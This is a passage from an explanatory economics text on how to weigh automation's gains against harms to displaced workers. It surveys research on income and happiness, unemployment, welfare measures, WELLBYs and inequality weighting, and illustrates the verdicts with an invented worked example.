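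Benefits may also save lives. O'Brien and colleagues found that robots raised deaths from suicide and overdoses among middle-aged men less in states with more generous unemployment insurance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Generous states differ from others in many ways, so the benefits may explain only part of the difference.

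## Income and happiness

People want higher real incomes partly because they expect to be happier with them. If higher incomes don't make people happier, premise 5 is doubtful, because automation would bring little benefit to weigh against the harm it does to people who lose their jobs.

Researchers measure happiness mainly as life satisfaction, which is a person's own rating of their life as a whole, or as mood, which is how they feel from moment to moment. To measure life satisfaction, the World Values Survey asks for a rating from 1 to 10, and the Gallup World Poll asks people to place their life on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. To measure mood, some surveys ask whether people felt happy, worried or sad for much of the previous day. Others prompt people on their phones several times a day to say how they feel, which avoids errors of memory. The two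 measures can disagree, since someone with a newborn baby may be tired and irritable all day and still rate their life a 9.

### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 the American economist Richard Easterlin compared incomes with happiness surveys and found a contradiction that now bears his name. Easterlin and O'Connor (2020), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, state it in two parts:

1. At any one time, richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, and richer countries are happier than poorer ones.
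2. Over the long run, countries whose incomes grow faster do not gain more happiness.

The Easterlin paradox concerns ratings of life as a whole, not mood. The claim is that happiness has not risen more where incomes grew faster. Happiness may still rise over time, and O'Connor (2026), in a later review titled *The Easterlin Paradox*, notes that it has done so over long periods in most countries.

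The second part is the relevant one for automation, because cheaper goods raise many people's real incomes together. If a general rise like this leaves people no happier, premises 1 to 4 could all be true without life feeling any better, and people who lost their jobs would still be worse off.

### The logarithmic relation

Researchers broadly agree on the first part. Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, used Gallup data on 1.5 million people in 158 countries from 2009 to 2019. They compared people in the same country and year, allowing for differences in age, sex, health, education, marriage and unemployment. Their estimate is

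difference in life satisfaction = 0.4 × ln(higher income ÷ lower income)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Only the ratio of the two incomes matters, so a 10% rise adds the same amount at any level.

| Yearly income | Gain from a 10% rise | Gain from an extra $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.038 points | 0.038 points |
| $50,000 | 0.038 points | 0.008 points |
| $100,000 | 0.038 points | 0.004 points |

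Doubling an income adds about 0.3 points on the 0 to 10 scale. By this formula, the 6% rise in real income from economy-wide automation in the earlier example would add 0.02 points, and the $150 saving on a single product would add about 0.001.

Richer people may be more satisfied for reasons other than money. Oparina and colleagues note that studies of Chinese identical twins and Swedish lottery winners find effects of a similar size, which suggests that much of the relation between income and satisfaction is causal. But in surveys that follow the same people from year to year, the effect estimated from changes in each person's income is only a quarter to a half as large as the effect estimated by comparing different people.

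### Mood at high incomes

In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' mood stopped improving with income at about $75,000 a year. But Matthew Killingsworth's *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021) found that mood improved with income as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

Kahneman and Killingsworth settled the matter together in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023), which reanalysed 1.7 million phone reports from 33,391 employed Americans. Among the least happy 15%, mood improved quickly with income up to $100,000 and hardly at all beyond that, perhaps because money doesn't relieve heartbreak, bereavement or depression. In the middle of the range, mood kept rising steadily with the logarithm of income. Among the happiest 30%, it rose faster above $100,000. The 2010 study missed the continued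 rise among happier people because it used yes-or-no questions about the previous day, to which most people with high incomes gave positive answers. Such questions can identify unhappy people but can't distinguish the happy from the very happy.

The overall effect of income on mood is small. Median mood was about five points higher on a 100-point scale at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000. In the 2010 data, a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as whether it was the weekend, and less than a third as much as a headache.

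### Whether growth raises life satisfaction

Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, rejected the Easterlin paradox. They found that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income across countries much as it does within them, and they found no income at which the gains stop. Economic growth within countries was also associated with rising happiness.

Easterlin and O'Connor reply that such studies cover too short a time. Happiness falls in recessions and rises again as the economy recovers, so about ten years of data may show only a recovery. They criticise a later version of the Stevenson and Wolfers study for leaving out the newest round of the World Values Survey and for dividing as much as 30 years of European data into ten-year periods.

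In their own test, they fitted long-run trends to each country's income and happiness and checked whether the two trends were related. They found no significant relation across 54 countries, observed for 28 years on average. By their estimate, a country that permanently raised its growth rate by one percentage point would need 1,000 years to gain one point of happiness.

That is less damning than it sounds, because the undisputed relation between people's incomes and their satisfaction also implies that adding a point would take centuries. The table converts four estimates to the same terms.

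| Source of the estimate | Happiness added per year by one extra point of growth | Years to gain one point |
|---|---|---|
| Easterlin and O'Connor, trends in 54 countries | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Easterlin and O'Connor, trends in 96 countries (14 years on average) | 0.002 | 500 |
| Oparina and colleagues, people in the same country | 0.004 | 250 |
| Oparina and colleagues, rich and poor countries | 0.0075 | 133 |

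Over 28 years, an extra point of growth would raise average satisfaction by about 0.11 points by the third estimate and 0.03 by the first. Effects this small are hard to detect because average satisfaction can change by more than that in a single year. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) compiles American polls in which it fell by 0.26 points between 2001 and 2002. The failure to find a significant relation is therefore weak evidence that growth has no effect on happiness.

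The result also depends on which countries are included. Easterlin and O'Connor leave out 13 formerly communist countries because their surveys began around the end of the economic collapse of the 1990s or later, and so show only the recovery. Including them produces a significant positive relation, so the paradox doesn't appear in the full data. The exclusion is still reasonable, since happiness did not recover faster in the countries in this group that grew faster.

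Oparina and colleagues followed 106 countries year by year and found that satisfaction rose with economic growth in low-income countries, even after controlling for health, social support, freedom, generosity and corruption. They found no significant effect in high-income countries. But their estimate for those countries before adding the controls was 1.2 points per unit of log income, twice the figure for all countries. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 2.8, so the data can't distinguish no effect from a very large one. Controlling for health and social support may also hide part of the effect of growth, if richer countries use their money to provide them.

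O'Connor objects to tests that use yearly figures, for the same reason as before. He also doubts that poor countries are an exception. By his figures, Nigeria's income per head more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 while its average life satisfaction fell.

### Comparison and adaptation

Easterlin's main explanation for the paradox is that people judge their incomes by comparing them with other people's. At any one time, the rich are more satisfied because most people have less than they do. When everyone's income rises, the standard of comparison rises too.

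Suppose satisfaction rises by 0.4 points for each one-unit increase in a person's own log income and falls by 0.3 points for each one-unit increase in everyone else's. Doubling one person's income adds 0.28 points to their satisfaction, but doubling everyone's adds only 0.07. Comparison with others would also hurt workers whom automation leaves behind. If one worker's pay falls by 5% while other people's incomes rise by 6%, the worker loses about 0.04 points, nearly twice as much as from the pay cut alone.

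The 0.3 is only an illustration, but *Does Relative Income Matter?* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2009) found that Americans are less happy with a given income when the people they compare themselves with earn more. Stevenson and Wolfers find that growth does raise happiness, so they think comparison plays a smaller role.

The second explanation is adaptation, meaning that people get used to what they have. Rafael Di Tella, John Haisken-De New and Robert MacCulloch followed German households in *Happiness Adaptation to Income and to Status in an Individual Panel* (2010) and found that much of the effect of a rise in income wore off within four years. As a counterexample, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini reported in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020) that large lottery prizes in Sweden raised winners' life satisfaction for more than a decade.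 Winners stay richer than the people around them, so their lasting satisfaction fits the comparison theory better than adaptation.

Growth may also bring harms that cancel its benefits, such as pollution or declining social trust. O'Connor cites research that found happiness more likely to rise with growth where income inequality was stable or falling and social trust did not decline. This finding is a reason for concern about automation, which Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate caused about half of the rise in wage inequality between groups of American workers since 1980.

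### What unemployment does to life satisfaction

Unemployed people are much less satisfied than their lower incomes would predict. In Oparina and colleagues' worldwide data, they score 0.45 points lower on satisfaction than otherwise similar people with the same household income. Their income would have to triple to make up the difference. If losing a job also cuts household income by 40%, the lost money accounts for another 0.2 points. Besides pay, work gives people company, a routine and a sense of being useful.

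People also seem to adapt less to unemployment than to higher pay. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (2008), the economist Andrew Clark and three colleagues tracked Germans through 20 years of surveys. People's satisfaction eventually recovered from a divorce, the death of a spouse or a layoff, but men who stayed unemployed showed little sign of adapting. The lasting damage to displaced workers' satisfaction may therefore depend more on how long they go without a job than on losing one.

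Easterlin drew a similar conclusion for whole countries, arguing that governments can raise happiness through full employment and a strong safety net. His main example was China, where incomes grew rapidly in the 1990s but happiness fell as unemployment rose and state support shrank. Happiness recovered after the government reduced unemployment and strengthened state support.

### Whether the scale itself shifts

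All these long-run comparisons assume that a score of 7 meant the same thing in 1960 as it does now. But the top of Gallup's ladder represents the best possible life, and people's idea of what is possible may improve as living standards rise. Someone could then feel much better than their grandparents did and still answer 7. Prati and Senik call this rescaling. It differs from adaptation, in which people really feel no better.

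Prati and Senik tried to correct for changes in how people use the rating scale by using a second question, which asks people to rate their lives as they were five years earlier. In 1959 Americans rated their lives at 6.58 on average. In 1964 a new sample rated their current lives at 6.81 but their lives in 1959 at only 5.92. Prati and Senik read this gap as a sign that people had become stricter in their ratings. Memory also plays a part, since people asked to rate their lives as of two weeks earlier gave ratings 0.12 points lower than they had at the time. Adding that to 5.92 gives 6.04, so satisfaction rose by 0.77 points between 1959 and 1964, rather than the 0.23 in the original answers.

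Repeating this up to 2008 gives a very different result. Average reported satisfaction shows no clear trend, but corrected satisfaction roughly doubles if the whole scale has shifted upwards and rises 2.5-fold if the scale has stretched. Income per head nearly tripled in the same period. Ukrainians reported being as satisfied in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018, but their corrected satisfaction fell by almost two points if the scale shrank.

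Prati and Senik's correction is probably too large. If the scale only shifted, American satisfaction rose by about six points, but under the logarithmic relation, tripling income would add less than half a point. Something other than income would have to explain nearly all of the rise. The method also assumes that people remember their lives five years ago at least as accurately as their lives two weeks ago. If they rate their lives five years ago about three-quarters of a point too low, the correction disappears. Prati and Senik acknowledge that adaptation could produce the same answers, because people may judge their past circumstances by their present standards.

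Even so, rescaling weakens the case that growth is pointless, since survey answers would stay flat if people felt better but graded their satisfaction more strictly. It does not weaken the evidence on unemployment. Prati and Senik applied their correction to answers from Germans surveyed every year in the 1980s. The table shows the change in satisfaction when a person became unemployed, with household income held constant, and the change their estimates imply for a 40% fall in that income.

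| Measure of satisfaction | Becoming unemployed | Losing 40% of household income |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | −0.84 | −0.13 |
| Corrected, if the scale shifts | −0.74 | −0.09 |
| Corrected, if the scale stretches | −0.50 | −0.08 |

People often misreport their incomes in surveys, which makes the effect of income on happiness look smaller than it is. But the estimated effect would have to be at least six times as large to match that of unemployment, whichever measure one uses.

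## Putting the gains and losses on one scale

Automation's gains come mostly in dollars, while some of its losses come in years of life. People compare health and money whenever they take a riskier job for higher pay. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $600 a year for an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying at work, together they receive $6 million for one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life.

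Such choices are imperfect evidence. Workers may not know the risk, or may have no better offer. They also trade their own safety for higher pay for themselves, which doesn't settle whether cheaper goods for one person can justify a shorter life for another.

### Consumption-equivalent welfare

Jones and Klenow (2016) made the best-known attempt to combine gains and losses in *Beyond GDP?* and its appendix. They imagine living a whole life as a random person in some country, then ask by what factor, λ, consumption in the United States would have to be multiplied for a random American life to be equally good. In a simplified version of their method, the logarithm of λ is the sum of four terms.

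| Term | Formula | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | (e − e₀) ÷ e₀ × [u + ln c + v(l) − s² ÷ 2] | The percentage difference in length of life, times the value of a year |
| Consumption | ln c − ln c₀ | The percentage difference in average consumption |
| Leisure | v(l) − v(l₀) | The value of working less |
| Inequality | −(s² − s₀²) ÷ 2 | The value of a smaller risk of being poor |

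Here e is life expectancy, c is average consumption, v(l) is the value of leisure time l, and s² is the variance of the logarithm of consumption, which measures inequality. The subscript ₀ marks the American figure. The constant u sets the value of being alive at all. Jones and Klenow chose it so that the rest of a 40-year-old American's life was worth about $6 million in 2007, or 170 years of consumption.

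The table gives some of their results for the early and mid-2000s.

| Country | Income per person (US = 100) | Welfare (US = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 75 | 97 |
| France | 67 | 92 |
| Russia | 37 | 21 |
| China | 10 | 6 |
| India | 6 | 3 |

France comes much closer to the United States on welfare than on income. Longer lives add about 16 log points to its welfare score, more equal leisure adds 12, more equal consumption 10 and more leisure 8, while consuming a smaller share of output subtracts 15. Income is still a good guide to the ranking, with a correlation of 0.98 between income and welfare across the 13 countries with detailed data, but the two figures typically differed by about 35%. Longer lives added more than a percentage point a year to welfare growth in much of the world. The main exception was sub-Saharan Africa, where life expectancy fell.

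To see what a loss of life costs on this scale, set American consumption at 1, so that ln c is zero. Then u is about 5, leisure and inequality subtract about half a point, and the bracket comes to roughly 4.5. A loss of a tenth of a year from a life expectancy of 78 costs

0.1 ÷ 78 × 4.5 = 0.0058

so consumption has to rise by about 0.6% to make up for it, or $290 a year for a household that spends $50,000. A whole year costs about 6%, which is as much as the entire gain from economy-wide automation in the earlier example. If a statistical life were worth $12 million instead of $6 million, these figures would roughly double.

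The loss is much larger for the people who bear it. The Pennsylvania evidence suggested that a man displaced at 40 may die 1 to 1.5 years earlier. With about 40 years left, he would need to consume 12% to 18% more for the rest of his life to make up for dying earlier, which is about as much as the lasting drop in his pay.

The same losses look small when spread across a country. The county study of robots implies 2,500 extra deaths a year. At $6 million each, they would come to $15 billion, or about 0.15% of what Americans spent on consumption in 2007. Even a modest saving from robots would be larger in total, although none of it would go to the people who died.

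Jones and Klenow list several limits of their measure. It covers the length of life but not illness. It is based on a single year, so it handles periods of transition badly, and it assumes that everyone has the same preferences. It also leaves out the natural environment and people's tendency to compare themselves with others.

A more troubling feature of the formula is that a year of life counts for less if a person is poor. By their figures, the rest of a 40-year-old's life is worth 170 years of consumption in the United States, 118 in Mexico, 53 in India and 13 in Malawi. For some people in the poorest countries the value of a year is negative, so the formula would count a longer life as a loss for them.

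### What people are able to do and be

The Indian economist Amartya Sen proposed a different basis for comparison, the capability approach. Sen uses "functionings" to mean the things a person manages to do or be, such as being well fed, being healthy or taking part in the life of a town. A person's capability is the set of functionings they could choose. Someone who fasts may be as hungry as someone who starves, but has greater capability because they could have eaten.

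The capability approach treats money as a means, because people differ in what they can do with it. A 10% cut in the price of cars does little for someone who can't drive. The approach also doesn't rely on reported satisfaction, since people who have long been poor or excluded may lower their hopes and say they are content. A displaced worker whose benefits fully replace the lost wage loses nothing by the consumption measure, but may still have lost the chance to use a skill or to choose where to live.

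Critics object that the approach doesn't produce a verdict. Sen declined to fix a list of capabilities or their weights, and thought each society should settle them through public debate. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum listed ten, and argued that a just society should bring everyone up to a minimum level of each. Capabilities are also hard to observe, because surveys record what people did, not what they could have done. In *On dashboards and indicators*, the economist Marc Fleurbaey (2026) describes one workaround, which is to use the average result among people from similar backgrounds as a measure of each person's opportunities.

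### Sets of indicators

Sen also helped lead a commission on measuring progress, with the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Jean-Paul Fitoussi. In its 2009 report to the French government, the commission recommended that statistical offices shift their attention from production to well-being and publish indicators for several aspects of life, including health, work, social ties and insecurity. In 2011 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, launched its Better Life Index, which covers 11 topics and lets users choose how much weight each topic gets.

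Separate indicators prevent a rise in income from hiding a fall in health. But Fleurbaey argues that they only postpone weighing one against another. A minister who uses a set of indicators to make consistent decisions is already giving them weights, whether or not anyone writes the weights down. The commission itself saw a use for summary numbers, and asked statistical offices to supply the data for building several.

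The latest official attempt, *Counting What Counts* (May 2026) by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, met the same difficulty. It proposed 31 indicators in four groups: basic principles such as peace and human rights, current well-being, equity, and sustainability. The group also wanted a headline number but could not agree on one. It described two options. One is household income per person, marked down in countries with high inequality. The other makes further deductions for poor results in areas such as health and the environment, weighted by people's own preferences.

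Governments are negotiating over the proposal. According to the United Nations (2026), some countries want no headline number, some want a few and some want a single index. Spain and Malaysia restarted the talks on 10 November, aiming for a General Assembly resolution. Among other proposals, Prettner, Zhang and colleagues (2026) favour "healthy lifetime income" in *GDP alone cannot measure human progress and well-being*, and the World Economic Forum (2026) wants to combine GDP with an index of living standards.

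The UN group wrote that judging artificial intelligence by its contribution to GDP alone would be "myopic", and cited the stagnant living standards of the Industrial Revolution as a warning. Its 31 indicators would pick up some effects of automation. Cheaper goods would raise household income, lost jobs would raise the rate of underused labour, and early deaths and chronic illness would lower healthy life expectancy. But no indicator covers the risk of losing one's income, and the one called "sense of security" measures whether people feel safe walking alone after dark.

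### Years weighted by life satisfaction

Another approach is to add up life satisfaction over time. One point on the 0 to 10 scale, for one person for one year, is a wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY. Someone who lives 40 more years at a score of 7 will have 280 WELLBYs. They would lose 7 by dying a year early, and 2 from a job loss that lowers their satisfaction by half a point for four years.

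The British government uses the method to assess policies. *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal*, published in 2021 by HM Treasury, the finance ministry, values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. If a programme raises satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the benefit is £2,600 per person per year. According to the Treasury's background paper on methods, the £10,000 figure is meant to match the value the government already puts on a year of good health, and the £16,000 figure comes from research on what people would pay for greater satisfaction.

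The method needs strong assumptions. What Works Wellbeing (2020), a British research centre, explains that it gives every person and every point on the scale equal value. A rise from 3 to 4 counts the same as a rise from 7 to 8, and one person's 7 has to mean the same as another's. Prati and Senik argue that people grade their lives more strictly as living standards rise. If so, comparisons over long periods are misleading.

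Satisfaction data can also give a different value for a harm than other methods do. In a study for the water company Anglian Water, cited in the Treasury guidance, satisfaction data put the cost of sewage flooding inside a home at about £145,000. Customers' answers about what they would pay to reduce the risk implied about £101,500. Those customers had to imagine a flood, while the satisfaction figure came from people who had been through one. But the people who had been flooded may also have differed from their neighbours in other ways.

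HM Treasury does not treat any of these totals as decisive. *The Green Book* (2026), its general manual for assessing policies, says that a single summary number isn't enough to judge whether a proposal is good value.

### One technology, several verdicts

An invented case shows how much the choice of measure matters. Take 100 workers, all aged 40 with 40 years left to live. Of these, 97 spend $50,000 a year and three spend $25,000. A new technology cuts all prices by 2%, so everyone can buy 2% more. For the three poorer workers it also does two kinds of harm:

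- Their jobs become less secure, which is as bad for them as a 6% pay cut. That is about the cost, in the earlier example, of moving from a 10% to a 20% yearly risk of losing a job without insurance. It also lowers their life satisfaction by 0.2 points, less than half the gap between unemployed people and others with the same income.
- They die a year earlier. At half the average consumption, the bracket in Jones and Klenow's formula falls from 4.5 to 3.8, so the lost year costs 3.8 ÷ 40, or 9.5% of consumption.

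With the gain from lower prices included, each of the three is as badly off as if their spending had dropped from $25,000 to about $21,800. The table uses an assumed average life rating of 7 for the 100 workers.

| Measure | Gain | Loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average real income | 2% | Almost none, because it leaves out health and worry | Better |
| Compensation test | $1,020 a year for each of 97 workers | $3,200 a year for each of three | Better, since about $100 from each winner would cover the losses |
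| Consumption-equivalent welfare | 2.0% | 0.5% | Better, by about 1.6% |
| WELLBYs, using the logarithmic relation of income and satisfaction | 32 | 44 | Worse |
| WELLBYs, using the Treasury's value (about $17,000) | about 240 | 44 | Better |
| Set of indicators | Income rises | Inequality rises, and average life expectancy falls by 11 days | None |
| Capability approach | Slightly more choice for 97 | Shorter and less secure lives for three | Depends on whether the three fall below an acceptable minimum |

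The two WELLBY rows differ only in how they convert money into satisfaction. If satisfaction rises by 0.4 points for each unit of log income, a point is worth $125,000 a year to someone who spends $50,000, so a 2% price cut adds very little satisfaction. At the Treasury's value for a point, the same cut adds more than seven times as much.

The deaths would barely change the national averages in a set of indicators. A fall of 11 days in life expectancy is smaller than the usual change from year to year, so only separate figures for the workers affected would show the harm.

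Fleurbaey also describes a libertarian measure, which compares each person's income after tax with their income before tax. It would show no change if the technology left everyone's tax rate the same.

### How much weight to give the worst off

Most of these verdicts are favourable partly because the 97 winners far outnumber the three losers. Fleurbaey sets out a standard formula for giving more weight to people who are badly off:

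social welfare = (average of y^(1−ρ))^(1÷(1−ρ))

Here y is each person's income after subtracting the cost of insecurity and lost years, as in the $21,800 above. ρ sets how much priority the worse off get. An extra dollar counts 2^ρ times as much for someone with $25,000 as for someone with $50,000. When ρ is 0, the formula gives the ordinary average. When ρ is 1, it gives the geometric mean and matches the consumption-equivalent conclusion.

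| ρ | Weight of a dollar for a worker with $25,000, compared with one with $50,000 | Change in social welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +1.8% |
| 1 | 2 | +1.6% |
| 2 | 4 | +1.0% |
| 3 | 8 | about zero |
| 5 | 32 | −4.2% |
| No upper limit | Only the worst off count | −12.8% |

The technology stops being an improvement once ρ reaches about 3. Researchers can estimate part of ρ from how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes a value of 1 and cites studies that found 1.3 and 1.5. The technology is still an improvement at all three values. Someone who rejects it on these figures must therefore give more weight to helping the worst off than the falling value of money alone would justify.

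### Facts and values

Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Estimates of how much sooner displaced workers die, if they do, differ widely between countries. If the three workers lost no years of life, the technology would pass at a ρ of 3 and fail only from about 5. Evidence could also settle how much satisfaction rises with money, which determines the WELLBY result in the example, and whether people's ratings mean the same thing in different decades.

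Evidence can't settle how much priority the worst off deserve, or whether a gain to many people can justify an early death for a few. It also can't settle whether a good life consists of feeling satisfied, getting what one wants or having real choices. Two people could agree on every figure in the example and still reach opposite conclusions if one used a ρ of 1 and the other a ρ of 5.

Economists can estimate the value of a statistical life by measuring how much extra pay workers accept for risk, but it is a moral question whether a poor worker's life should count for less because the worker accepts less for the same risk. Many governments avoid the problem by using one value for everybody.

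Discounting gives future gains and losses less weight than present ones. HM Treasury discounts money by 3.5% a year for the first 30 years but health by only 1.5%, because it assumes that people who grow richer value an extra pound less but an extra year of life just as much. A health loss 30 years from now therefore keeps 64% of its weight, while a money gain at the same date keeps 36%. This matters for automation because job loss can still raise death rates 20 years later. With a single rate of 3.5%, those later deaths would count for about a third less.
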